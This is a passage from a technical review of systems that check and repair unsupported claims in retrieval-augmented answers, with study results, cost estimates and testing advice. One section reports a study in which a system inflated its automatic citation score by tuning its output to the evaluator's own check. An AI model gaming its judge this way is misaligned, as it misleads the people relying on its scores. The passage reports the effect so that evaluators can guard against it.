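2. For each question, the system fetches five web pages and keeps the most relevant snippet of up to four sentences.
3. An agreement model works out how the text and the snippet would each answer the question, and decides whether the two answers differ.
4. If they do, an edit model identifies the words to change and writes a new version of the text. The system then moves on to the next snippet.

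In an example from the prompts, a text says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The snippet gives about two hours, so the edit changes only that figure. To prevent large rewrites, the program rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the original length.

Gao and colleagues scored how much of the text survived as

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / original length, 0)

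Intent is 1 if human annotators judged that the edit fully kept the purpose of the text, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. For instance, RARR corrected 2016 to 2015 in a text about when an Indian pay commission submitted its report. That changed one character out of 131, so preservation was 1 − 1/131, or about 0.99. An incorrect one-digit change would get the same score if annotators judged that it kept the text's purpose, so the measure needs to be paired with a check that the evidence supports the edited text.

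The table gives results, as percentages, for Google's PaLM model's answers to Natural Questions. EFEC is an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia claims. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, has its own step for researching and revising a reply.

| Editor | Sentences fully supported before | After | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 |
| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 |

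EFEC raised the share of supported sentences mainly by deleting text, often reducing a passage to one sentence. RARR kept most of the text but left more than half of the sentences without full support. Much better results were possible, because when the researchers edited 30 of the answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, preservation was still 88%.

RARR can replace a correct name with a wrong one from a misleading page. One text correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page from MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. A gate that looks only for names absent from the evidence would have allowed this edit, because MeTV was in the evidence. Avoiding the error would have required evidence about the original broadcast.

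The agreement model does prevent some bad edits. With it switched off, the editor changed a statement about how one starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef to match a snippet about how ballast water often introduces foreign marine species. The snippet didn't mention that starfish. The same kind of check should have stopped the menu sentence from replacing the one about ambience, because a remark about the menu doesn't answer a question about ambience.

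RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. If its search for Osmund's chief executive failed, it would probably leave the name Martin Hale in the answer, while a removal-only method would delete it. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation because, although some of these claims need no source, others are invented.

Later work improved the searching more than the editing. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps RARR's revision stage but replaces pronouns with the names they stand for and then searches for individual facts. FIDES beat RARR by 0.13 to 0.19 on a 0-to-1 score that combines how much of the answer the evidence supports with how much of the evidence is useful.

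Hardly any of that gain came from the edits. On answers by GPT-3.5, editing changed FIDES's support score by −0.002 to +0.016 across five datasets. Yan and colleagues suggest that the checker missed small errors and that the editor introduced new ones. They classed 43.75% of GPT-3.5's edits as abnormal, compared with 35% for both Gemini 1.0 and Llama 2 70B, and 20% for Llama 3 70B. Current models probably edit more reliably, but the differences between these models are a good reason to test the editing model separately from the search.

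### Tracing what depends on a changed name

RARR's edits raised the accuracy of short answers drawn from Natural Questions texts by about 5%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, all the editors lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%. Part of the problem may be that RARR corrects a fact without correcting the steps that follow from it. One text argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion.

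A wrong bridge entity causes the same problem in a multi-hop answer. Suppose the model named an invented company, Kestrel Group, as Tarnbrook's owner and then searched for Kestrel's chief executive. The table shows what happens if the system corrects only the owner's name.

| Original sentence | Status before the edit | Status after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Kestrel Group bought Tarnbrook in 2019." | Wrong owner | Correct, with Osmund Holdings as the owner |
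| "Its chief executive is Lena Voss." | True of Kestrel | False, because "its" now means Osmund's |
| "Edith Farrow founded Tarnbrook." | Supported | Unchanged |

The edit has turned a true sentence about the wrong company into a false one about the right company. The system therefore has to find everything that rests on the old name before it edits:

1. Put the full subject back into each claim, so that "its chief executive" becomes "Kestrel Group's chief executive", and mark every claim that contains the wrong name.
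2. Look through the search log for queries that used the name, and mark the claims that rely on what those queries returned.
3. Mark any conclusion drawn from a marked claim, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
4. Take out the marked claims, search for the same facts about the correct entity, and put back only what the evidence supports.

The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a database algorithm called Delete and Rederive as a precedent. The algorithm removes every record that a change might affect, then restores those that still have support. Removing too much at first is safer than missing a dependent claim, provided the second step restores the claims that are still supported. The survey recommends separately measuring the size of the edit, the amount of affected work revisited, and the amount of valid work preserved. A single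 retention score would not show that a repair had changed one word but left three dependent sentences wrong.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of removal on maths problems. GPT-4o generated a graph linking each claim in a solution to the claims it depended on. The system then removed doubtful claims and anything that depended on them. The researchers used other examples to set the cut-off for removal. About 90% of the filtered solutions had no errors or missing steps, and close to 80% of the claims remained.

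The researchers also asked the model to complete the filtered solutions. Its error rate on the original problems was 28%. At the filter's strictest setting, the rate fell to 10% when the filter had removed dependent claims, but only to 26% when it had judged each claim alone. At the loosest setting, the rates were closer, at 14% and 18.8%. Leftover steps that rest on a removed claim seem to make the repair harder.

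The method did not work for biographies, where the graphs made no sense and contained loops. GPT-4o also had difficulty drawing graphs for long outputs. Most facts in a biography do not depend on each other. The same is often true of an answer about a company, so it makes sense to trace dependence only where the system used one result to find the next.

Other evidence suggests that a detailed graph adds little. The system in *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled three solutions to each problem and used a verifier to settle the points where they disagreed. If the majority answer depended on a refuted claim, the system removed that claim and any claims that depended on it, kept the rest as context and wrote one new solution. Across 4,868 questions, this corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong with Qwen2.5-7B, and corrected 38 and made 7 wrong with Llama-3.1-8B.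 But on a sample of 160 questions, the full system got 118 right, compared with 117 for a version without the graph and 116 for a simple majority vote. The questions covered maths, logic and medicine, and the system did not use retrieval.

The test closest to a RAG repair is in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026). Diehl and Lim's agent keeps a list of conclusions while it reads, to help it choose the next document, but writes its final answer from only the question and the sentences it has read. In one variant, they linked each conclusion to the earlier ones it depended on. When a conclusion changed, they used extra model calls to revise those that depended on it. This variant had a lower F1 than the standard agent in five of six comparisons, and four of those drops, of 3.0 to 5.1 points, were statistically significant.

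The revisions probably did not cause the lower scores. A version that made the same extra calls but ignored their results also scored below the standard agent in all six comparisons. Applying the revisions significantly improved on ignoring them only on MuSiQue with Claude Haiku 4.5, where F1 rose by 2.3 points. MuSiQue has the longest chains of the three datasets, so revising dependent conclusions should help most there.

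For a typical answer with two or three hops, it seems reasonable for the system to keep the sentences that don't depend on the changed name, search again for the later hops, and rewrite all the dependent sentences together from the collected passages. Patching them one at a time takes more calls, and each edit could miss a link.

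## What repair does to the correctness of answers

A repair can give an answer better support without making it more correct, and a misleading page from the new search can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers therefore need to score correctness before and after a repair.

No published study appears to carry out the whole procedure: flagging an unsupported name in a finished answer, searching again, editing only the affected part and scoring the result. Several studies come close. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) searches again for every short answer, without flagging anything first. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) searches again before the model writes an answer, when the passages for one hop lack the needed fact. The table compares these studies with other work.

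| Study | What triggers a repair | New search | What the repair changes | Correctness scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | An unsupported name | No | Nothing | No |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | An unsupported claim | No | One claim | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Nothing, as it searches for every point | Yes | A few words | For some answers |
| Min and colleagues | Two names that never occur together in training text | Yes | The sentence the model has just written | Yes |
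| Huang and Deng | Nothing, as it searches for every answer | Yes | The whole short answer | Yes |
| Mo and colleagues | A missing fact at one hop | Yes | The passages the model will answer from | Yes |
| *Doctor-RAG* | An answer already known to be wrong | Sometimes | The steps from the first mistake onwards | Yes |

### Searching again for every answer

Huang and Deng's system drafts a short answer from up to five web snippets. It then searches with the question alone and with the question plus the draft. If the question asks for a person, place, date or number, it also searches for the draft alone. A model reads all the snippets and either keeps the draft or revises it. A rule-based check blocks a revision if it shares no word or figure with the snippet the model cites for it.

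On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, repair raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. The Claude version revised only 5.6% of its answers, and these revisions turned 180 wrong answers into right ones and 8 right answers into wrong ones. In one successful repair, the draft named Collin Roesler as the 2018 winner of an oceanography award, but the second search found a list naming Annick Bricaud.

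Some of the harmful revisions were wrong-relation errors. One question was who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the revision changed the answer to Indira Gandhi because the new evidence mentioned the government behind the appointment. The rule-based check looks only for shared words, so it cannot catch this kind of error.

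It is unclear how much of the improvement came from new evidence. On 300 HotpotQA questions, repair raised Claude's exact match score from 70.0 to 76.0. But that version of HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs with each question, and the first pass could keep all ten, so the second search probably had nothing new to find. Just asking the model to reconsider raised the score to 74.7. Reconsidering the same text therefore explains most of the HotpotQA gain. It may also explain part of the SimpleQA gain, where no experiment separated the effect of reconsidering from that of new evidence.

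The system scored the same on HotpotQA when the second search used only the original question, without the draft answer. But the search again could not return different paragraphs, so this result isn't useful evidence about whether the draft answer contaminates the query.

### Searching again only where a fact is missing

Mo and colleagues tested whether a system can search less by first checking which hops need it. Their system works as follows:

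1. GPT-4.1-mini writes a sub-question for the next hop.
2. BM25 returns three passages, which join those from earlier hops.
3. A small model, DeBERTa, reads the sub-question and the passages and predicts whether they contain the needed fact.
4. If DeBERTa predicts that they don't, the system searches again before going on to the next hop.

To search again, the system either rephrases the sub-question and adds three more passages, or fetches 20 candidates, reranks them with a more accurate model and keeps the best three.

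DeBERTa was trained on 46,610 hops labelled by GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched human judgements on 92% of a sample of 200, and DeBERTa's labels matched GPT-4.1-mini's on 79.4% of the test hops. Some of DeBERTa's errors may come from its input limit of 1,500 characters. By the third hop the system may have collected nine passages, so the needed fact can lie beyond that limit.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, and the number of extra searches per question.

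| Dataset and new search | No extra search | Search at every hop | Search at flagged hops | Extra searches, every hop | Extra searches, flagged hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, adding passages | 51.9 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| MuSiQue, reranking | 51.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 | 2.65 | 1.33 |
| HotpotQA, adding passages | 48.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, adding passages | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 2.15 | 1.16 |

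On MuSiQue, searching only at flagged hops was about as accurate as searching at every hop and took half as many searches. It scored one point higher when adding passages, but that is about 24 of 2,417 questions and could be chance. The saving in searches is better supported. It also held with Contriever, an embedding retriever, where 1.20 extra searches per question raised accuracy from 51.2% to 54.7%.

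The search method affected answer accuracy more than the choice of which hops to search again. At flagged hops, reranking raised accuracy by 8.5 points and adding passages raised it by 3.7. A more accurate checker might not have helped much, because answer accuracy was only 54.9% even when the system added passages at exactly the hops where the needed passage was missing.

#### Why the other datasets differ

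On HotpotQA, searching at every hop beat searching only at flagged hops by 3.9 points. Mo and colleagues argue that unnecessary searches do little harm when a question has only two hops. But the checker, which they had trained on MuSiQue, also missed many hops. It flagged 30.7% of HotpotQA hops, although 46.9% lacked the needed passage. After they retrained it on HotpotQA, the gain from searching at flagged hops rose from 5.1 points to 8.7, close to the 9.0 from searching at every hop, though the test of the retrained checker seems to have been smaller. A company that wants to use such a checker should probably train it on its own questions.

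On 2WikiMultihopQA, extra searches did not change accuracy, even though the checker flagged 54.1% of hops. The researchers suspect that most of these flags did not point to real gaps. But this checker, which they had retrained on the dataset, agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's labels 97.4% of the time. It seems more likely that the passages lacked the facts and the model had learned them in training, since the questions are about well-known people and works. Those answers would be correct but unsupported, like the one naming Priya Raman, so a new search could improve their support without changing accuracy.

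#### Longer questions

On MuSiQue's three-hop questions, adding passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1. The researchers attribute this to unneeded passages misleading the model at later hops. This supports checking before searching, but each change is only about 16 of 760 questions. Searching at every hop did better on two-hop questions, and the two approaches produced similar gains on four-hop questions.

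Accuracy also fell as the number of flags rose. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when it flagged no hops, 52.9% when it flagged one and 8.5% when it flagged four. Targeted searching raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on questions with no flags and by 17.0 on those with four, although only 47 questions had four.

Flagging a hop when its best BM25 score is below the median is simpler than using DeBERTa and predicted wrong answers slightly better. The number of flags had a correlation with correctness of −0.254 using BM25, −0.216 using DeBERTa and −0.282 when both had to flag the hop. BM25 scores take no extra computation, so they are worth trying to trigger another search, though the researchers did not test this.

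#### Gaps that searching cannot fill

Searching again raised accuracy when the first search had missed the needed passage, by 8.6 points with added passages and by 25.3 points with reranking. When the system already had the right passage but it lacked the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

The 2022 newspaper report that mentions Osmund's chief executive without naming anyone is a similar case. Another page might give the name, but the researchers found that in 97.7% of these cases on MuSiQue, no other passage stated the missing fact.

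It is hard to tell how often this happens. Of roughly 6,400 hops on MuSiQue, the paper counts 1,749 under one definition of a retrieved passage and 598 under a narrower one. GPT-4.1-mini also classified each fact as present or absent, and where it disagreed with human annotators, it had usually missed a fact they found.

All these results come from one answering model, GPT-4.1-mini. Improving the model itself may help as much as extra searching. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 654 of its own successful runs, accuracy on MuSiQue rose 3.5 points, from 48.1% to 51.6%. The starting score is 3.8 points lower than the one in the search experiments, and the paper does not explain the difference.

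### Restarting from the first mistake

Mo and colleagues' method acts before the model answers. *Doctor-RAG* instead starts from the full record of a failed run, including its reasoning, queries and passages. A diagnosis model finds the first mistake and sorts it into one of four types. The system keeps the steps before the mistake and applies the repair for that type.

| Error type | What went wrong | Repair | Failed runs | Share repaired |
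|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer is right but worded differently from the reference | Write at least ten versions of the answer | 376 | 39.5% |
| Reasoning | The passages were sufficient, but the model misused them | Reason again from the same passages | 420 | 24.1% |
| Retriever | A sound query failed to find the evidence | Reword the query and fetch more results | 1,633 | 17.1% |
| Search | The query was vague or rested on a made-up name or false assumption | Plan and run new searches | 702 | 13.1% |

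To separate the last two types, the diagnosis model checks where each name in a query came from. A name is acceptable if it appears in the question or in earlier evidence. If the model invented Kestrel Group as Tarnbrook's owner, "Kestrel Group chief executive" is a bad query even though it is clear and specific.

The researchers compared this approach with three others on the same failed runs from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. One reruns the system from the start. Another verifies each step and retries from the last good one. The third, RAG-Critic, makes a new plan based on broad error types. The table shows, for Qwen3-8B, the percentage of failed answers that became exact matches. ReAct, Search-o1 and Search-R1 are agents that alternate between reasoning and searching.

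| Agent | Run again | Verify and retry | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2 | 8.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| Search-o1 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| Search-R1 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 19.8 |

Doctor-RAG was also faster. It took 937 seconds, including diagnosis, to try to repair all of ReAct's failures on the three datasets, while rerunning everything took 2,482 seconds and RAG-Critic took 17,150. With Llama-3.1-8B, Doctor-RAG repaired 15.5% of ReAct's failures and rerunning repaired 9.6%.

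#### Help from the reference answers

These repair rates are probably higher than a live system could achieve. The researchers used reference answers to pick out the failed runs, so repair could not damage a correct answer. A live system has to rely on flags, many of which would mark correct answers.

The diagnosis model also receives the correct answer during the test, so it can look for the step that led away from that answer. This is much easier than finding a mistake without knowing the answer. The system does not receive the correct answer when it is rerun.

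Scoring is also generous for format errors, because a repair counts as successful if any of the ten or more versions of the answer matches the reference, whereas a user would need one answer. Format repairs make up almost a quarter of the successes, so counting them all as failures would lower the overall repair rate from about 20% to 15%. Rerunning fixed about 13% on average across the three agents. The advantage in accuracy over rerunning could therefore be small, though the saving in time is more convincing.

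#### The value of locating and naming the mistake

Keeping the earlier steps seemed to help. On MuSiQue, the full system repaired 11.4% of failures, averaged over the three agents. The rate fell to 8.6% when the system restarted from the beginning instead of from the first mistake, and to 6.3% when it used one general repair for every error type.

The evidence that precise error types help repair is weaker. The diagnosis model chose the same error type as a much larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in 81.3% of cases. The system repaired 22.1% of the cases where the two models agreed and 10.5% of those where they disagreed, but the disputed cases may be harder. To test this, the researchers reran the repairs on the 587 disputed cases with each model's labels. The larger model's labels raised the repair rate only from 17.2% to 19.8%. The paper does not explain why the original labels produced 17.2%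 in this test and 10.5% before.

Most of the disputes were over whether to label an error a retriever error or a search error. Repairing either kind involves new searches, which may explain why the labels made so little difference.

### Supplying the missing evidence directly

A repair can fail because the search found nothing useful or because the model did not use what the search found. Two studies separate these causes by giving the model the missing evidence.

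Diehl and Lim started with 6,000 answers from an agent that chooses which paragraphs to read, using GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Of these answers, 2,758 failed exact match, and in 1,248 of those failures the agent had missed at least one needed paragraph. They asked the model to answer those questions again under three conditions.

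| Text given to the model | Answers that became exact matches | Share of the 1,248 |
|---|---|---|
| The same paragraphs as before | 17 | 1.4% |
| Up to two more paragraphs, chosen by the model | 174 | 13.9% |
| All the missing paragraphs | 335 | 26.8% |

The new evidence caused the improvement, since answers barely improved when the model tried again with the same text. But nearly three-quarters of the answers failed even when the model had all the evidence it needed. Some of those failures were only differences in wording. The average word-overlap F1 rose from 21.1 to 49.7, a larger improvement than exact match shows.

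In the other 1,510 failures, the agent had already read every needed paragraph. Better searching could therefore have fixed at most about 335 of the 2,758 failures (12%), even if it had always found the missing paragraphs.

#### When the system does not know which answers are wrong

The researchers then applied extra reading to all 6,000 questions. The model received the question, the text it had already read and the titles of the unread paragraphs, and chose whether to read up to two of those paragraphs. If it read any, it wrote a new answer.

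The system requested more text on 2,915 questions, including 1,260 that it had already answered correctly. This corrected 211 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong, raising exact match from 54.0% to 56.2%. It took 10,841 more model calls, or about 85 for each net correct answer gained.

Diehl and Lim's agent lost 2.6% of its correct answers this way, compared with about 0.3% for Huang and Deng's system with Claude. The datasets and models differ, but how each system changes its answers probably matters too. Huang and Deng's system keeps the draft unless the evidence strongly favours another answer, while Diehl and Lim's agent discards its old answer whenever it reads more. A repair system should therefore keep the original text by default and require evidence for each change.

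#### A test with one decisive fact

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested the effect of new evidence on a simpler, artificial task. The model sees a table of five candidates and has to decide whether exactly one qualifies. The table is missing one value that could change the outcome. The prompt tells the model that missing means unknown, and the model can look the value up once.

In 33 of 512 responses, Qwen3-32B named a candidate without looking up the value. Bronder returned to the point where the model did this and continued the conversation in three ways. The inserted lookup results had the same format and length and differed by one character.

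| Lookup result | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A value that supported its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value | Kept the unsupported answer in 33 of 33 cases |

In a separate experiment, Bronder added an automatic check that tried every possible value for the missing entry and flagged the model's answer if the correct outcome depended on that value. It flagged 21 of 64 answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. Supplying the missing value corrected all 10 and left the 11 unchanged, raising the number of correct answers from 54 to 64. The check needed no reference answers because it tested only whether the evidence supported each answer.

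Real repairs are unlikely to work this well. The program could identify exactly which answers lacked support, whereas a verifier that reads ordinary text makes many mistakes. The lookup also always returned the right entry. In every correction, the model withdrew a name and answered that no candidate was established, so it never had to find the right name to replace a wrong one. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, looked up the value in all 512 responses, which left nothing to repair.

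The success rate was probably much higher in Bronder's task because one value decided the answer. Diehl and Lim's models had to find the relevant sentence among several paragraphs and combine it with others. A passage that states "The group's chief executive since 2021 is Priya Raman" should be easier to use than two passages that imply it.

Both studies found that a second attempt without new information rarely helps. Reconsidering the same text did raise exact match by 4.7 points in Huang and Deng's HotpotQA test, but all the needed paragraphs were available there, whereas Diehl and Lim chose cases where some were missing. So rereading can help when the passages already contain the answer, and searching is worthwhile when they don't.

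### What local repair costs compared with starting again

The following example estimates the cost of repairing one flagged claim in an answer with five claims. It excludes the first check, which both approaches need, and any search fees.

Diehl and Lim's agent used an average of about 4,285 input tokens and 1,155 output tokens per question. They list GPT-4.1 Mini's prices as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, running the agent again would cost

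(4,285 × 0.40 + 1,155 × 1.60) / 1,000,000 = $0.0036

The system must also check the new answer, because any of its claims may differ from the old ones. If checking a claim takes 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, five checks cost $0.0024. Including these checks, full regeneration costs about $0.0060.

Local repair needs four short model calls. The token counts in this table are invented but plausible.

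| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 300 | 30 | $0.00017 |
| Judge the new passages | 1,000 | 60 | $0.00050 |
| Edit the claim | 500 | 60 | $0.00030 |
| Check the edited claim | 1,000 | 50 | $0.00048 |
| Total | 2,800 | 200 | $0.00144 |

One local repair uses about a quarter of the resources needed to regenerate the answer. Each flagged claim needs its own repair, so four repairs use nearly as many resources as regenerating the answer.

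The cost per corrected answer also depends on how often each method works. Rerunning ReAct corrected 12.2% of wrong answers. At that rate, one correction would cost about 1.2 cents with local repair and 4.9 cents with regeneration. At Doctor-RAG's rate of 21.8%, local repair would cost about 0.7 cents per correction, but that rate depends partly on the reference answers.

#### The effect of false alarms

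False alarms reduce the saving because the system pays for repairs that nobody needed. Suppose again that 5% of claims are unsupported. The verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested would then flag about 30% of all claims. Across 1,000 answers with five claims each:

- The verifier raises about 1,500 flags, and repairing each one locally costs $2.16 in total.
- If the flags fall independently, about 832 answers have at least one, and regenerating each of those once costs $4.96.

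Local repair is still cheaper, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4. Since most of the flags would be wrong, removing false alarms could save more money than finding a cheaper way to edit.

Regenerated answers go through the same verifier, which would also flag about 83% of them. A system that kept regenerating until an answer passed would write about six versions of each answer on average, and most of the rejected versions would contain no unsupported claim.

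#### When the mistake comes early

The calculation assumes that nothing else depends on the flagged claim. In a three-hop answer, the first two searches can be reused if the mistake is at the last hop, but almost nothing can be reused if it is at the first.

A reasonable rule is to repair locally when one or two claims have confirmed flags and no later step relied on them. If later steps relied on a wrong name, the system should restart from the hop where that name first appeared. Regenerating the whole answer makes sense mainly when the wrong name first appeared in the first hop, or when most of the claims need repair.

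## Testing a check-and-repair system before relying on it

Published results depend on each study's questions, documents and models, so anyone who plans to use a check-and-repair system should test it with the questions, documents and models they will use. The basic test is to collect questions with known answers, run the system on them with and without repair, and score both answers to each question.

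### Counting corrected and damaged answers

Suppose two systems each raise the number of correct answers from 700 to 730 out of 1,000. The counts in this table are invented.

| Before repair | After repair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 40 |
| Right | Right | 698 | 660 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 268 | 230 |

Both systems gain three points, but system B breaks 40 answers that were right and system A breaks only two.

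A published net gain can also include correct answers that the repair made wrong. When Mo and colleagues searched again at flagged hops on MuSiQue, accuracy rose by 3.7 points, or about 89 of 2,417 questions. The 95% confidence interval for that gain, 2.2 to 5.2 points, implies that roughly 350 answers changed between right and wrong, with about 220 corrected and about 130 made wrong.

Some answers may change by chance rather than because of the new searches, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Running the system twice without the repair step shows how many answers change by chance.

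The test must also include questions the system already answers well. The RECTIFY workbench from Murugaraj and colleagues reruns only failed cases, so it cannot show whether a change that applies to every question makes the other answers worse.

### Comparisons that show where a gain comes from

| Comparison | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| No repair | Whether the whole system helps |
| Search again for every answer | Whether the flags save searches without losing corrections |
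| Search again for the same number of answers, chosen at random | Whether the flags pick better answers to repair than chance does |
| Search again using flags from reference data | How much a better checker could help |
| Regenerate the flagged answers with no new evidence | How much of the gain comes from a second attempt |

Mo and colleagues ran the first, second and fourth of these. They did not run the random comparison, so the value of their flags can only be estimated. On MuSiQue, reranking at every hop gained 9.1 points, so reranking at a random half of the hops might gain about 4.5. Reranking at the flagged half gained 8.5, which suggests that the flags were useful. This estimate is rough because a search at one hop can change what happens at the next.

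Even random flags weakly predicted wrong answers. The number of random flags on a question had a correlation of −0.066 with correctness, compared with −0.216 for the trained checker's flags. This is probably because longer questions have more hops to flag and are also harder. A checker's flags can therefore look informative partly because longer questions get more of them.

The regeneration test matters because reconsidering the same text produced most of Huang and Deng's gain on HotpotQA. The test should use the same answers, passages and number of model calls as the repair.

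Reference flags can mark wrong answers, unsupported claims or passages that the search missed, so anyone reporting the test should say which kind they used. None of these flags is available in live use, so the result indicates what better flags could achieve but does not predict how the system will perform.

### Testing whether a gain could be chance

McNemar's test suits this design because both versions answer the same questions. It uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong. If repair made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. With b answers corrected and c broken, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

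χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For system B, χ² is (70 − 40 − 1)²/110 = 7.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. At the same rates on only 300 questions, system B would correct 21 answers and break 12. The gain would still be three points, but χ² would be only 1.9 and p about 0.16.

When few answers change, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does in comparing two language models. On 300 questions, system A might correct 10 answers and break one. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 11 coin tosses is 2 × 12/2¹¹, or about 0.012. A test of 300 questions is therefore large enough to show that system A's three-point gain is significant, but too small to show the same for system B's equal gain.

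#### How many questions to use

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a sample-size formula for paired tests. For right-or-wrong scores, it can be written as

N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gain and d is the share of questions whose result changes. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. For a three-point gain, g is 0.03:

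- System A changes 3.4% of results, so it needs about 290 questions.
- System B changes 11%, so it needs about 950.
- A system that changed 33% would need about 2,900.

A pilot on 100 or 200 questions gives a first estimate of d. The formula matters because many calculators assume that each system answers a separate set of questions. In Kotawala's example, with one model at 65% and another at 60%, the right number of questions was 1,028, but a natural adjustment to the output of three common tools gave 515.

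All these numbers are calculated as if the questions were independent. Fifty questions about the same handbook provide less evidence than fifty about different documents, because one page missing from the handbook can affect many of the answers. Testing several repair methods also raises the chance that one will look good by luck. Mulakkayala and colleagues guarded against this by choosing five comparisons in advance and correcting the p-values for the number of tests.

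### Why a high support score is not enough

A system can remove every unsupported name without answering the question. Here are five possible final answers about who runs Tarnbrook's owner. In the last one, the search has found the page about Raman.

| Final answer | Unsupported names | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|
| "Martin Hale runs the Osmund Group." | 1 | Wrong answer |
| The sentence is deleted | 0 | No answer and no explanation |
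| "The Osmund Group has a chief executive." | 0 | True but useless |
| "The retrieved documents do not name the chief executive." | 0 | A clear admission that the answer is missing |
| "Priya Raman runs the Osmund Group." | 0 | Correct answer |

A score that counts unsupported names treats the last four as equally good.

Scores based on citations have the same weakness. The US standards agency NIST runs TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives a sentence 1 point if its cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences.

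An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence with no citation has a precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5. Deleting the second and third sentences raises both scores to 1.

TREC therefore also measures completeness. Assessors edit a list of facts that a good answer needs, then check how many of the vital ones each answer fully states. In the fully manual evaluation, the best entry scored only 0.39. For a repair test, scoring answers against a similar list would be better than measuring the share of text kept, because replacing a useful fact with an irrelevant sentence would not earn credit.

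#### Checking with the judge's own test

A repair system can also inflate its score by using the same model and prompt as the judge that evaluates it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that discarded any sentence that failed the evaluator's citation check. In one TREC task, this raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99.

In a different TREC task, where people judged the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly. Some of the improvement may also be real, since one team member compared two reports and found the citations in the filtered one more faithful.

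A repair system that searches and rewrites until its verifier accepts the answer filters answers in much the same way. The final judge should therefore use a different model and prompt from the verifier, and people should check some of its verdicts.

#### What to report beside support

The results should include correctness, the share of required facts that remain after repair, and how often the system declines to answer. The test needs some questions that the documents can't answer, so that declining is sometimes correct. Murugaraj and colleagues included 16 such questions in their set of 100.

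Declined answers need their own category, like the "not attempted" grade that Xie and colleagues used alongside "correct" and "incorrect". Otherwise, the test will show no improvement when the system replaces a wrong answer with an admission that the evidence is missing. Replacing a right answer with that admission is damage, but less serious than replacing it with a wrong name.

Automatic judges can also misjudge whether a response declines to answer. Xie and colleagues' judge agreed with a human on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge counted a response as declining when the human did not, so a vague answer could get undeserved credit.

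### How far automatic judges can be trusted

Mulakkayala and colleagues' three judge models flagged different numbers of the 916 answers as containing unsupported content, as the table shows. The last two columns compare each judge's verdicts on the original answers with the human annotations in RAGTruth.

| Judge | Before repair | After rewriting | Clean answers labelled clean | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
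| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 25.6% | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 21.6% | 0.203 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.029 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

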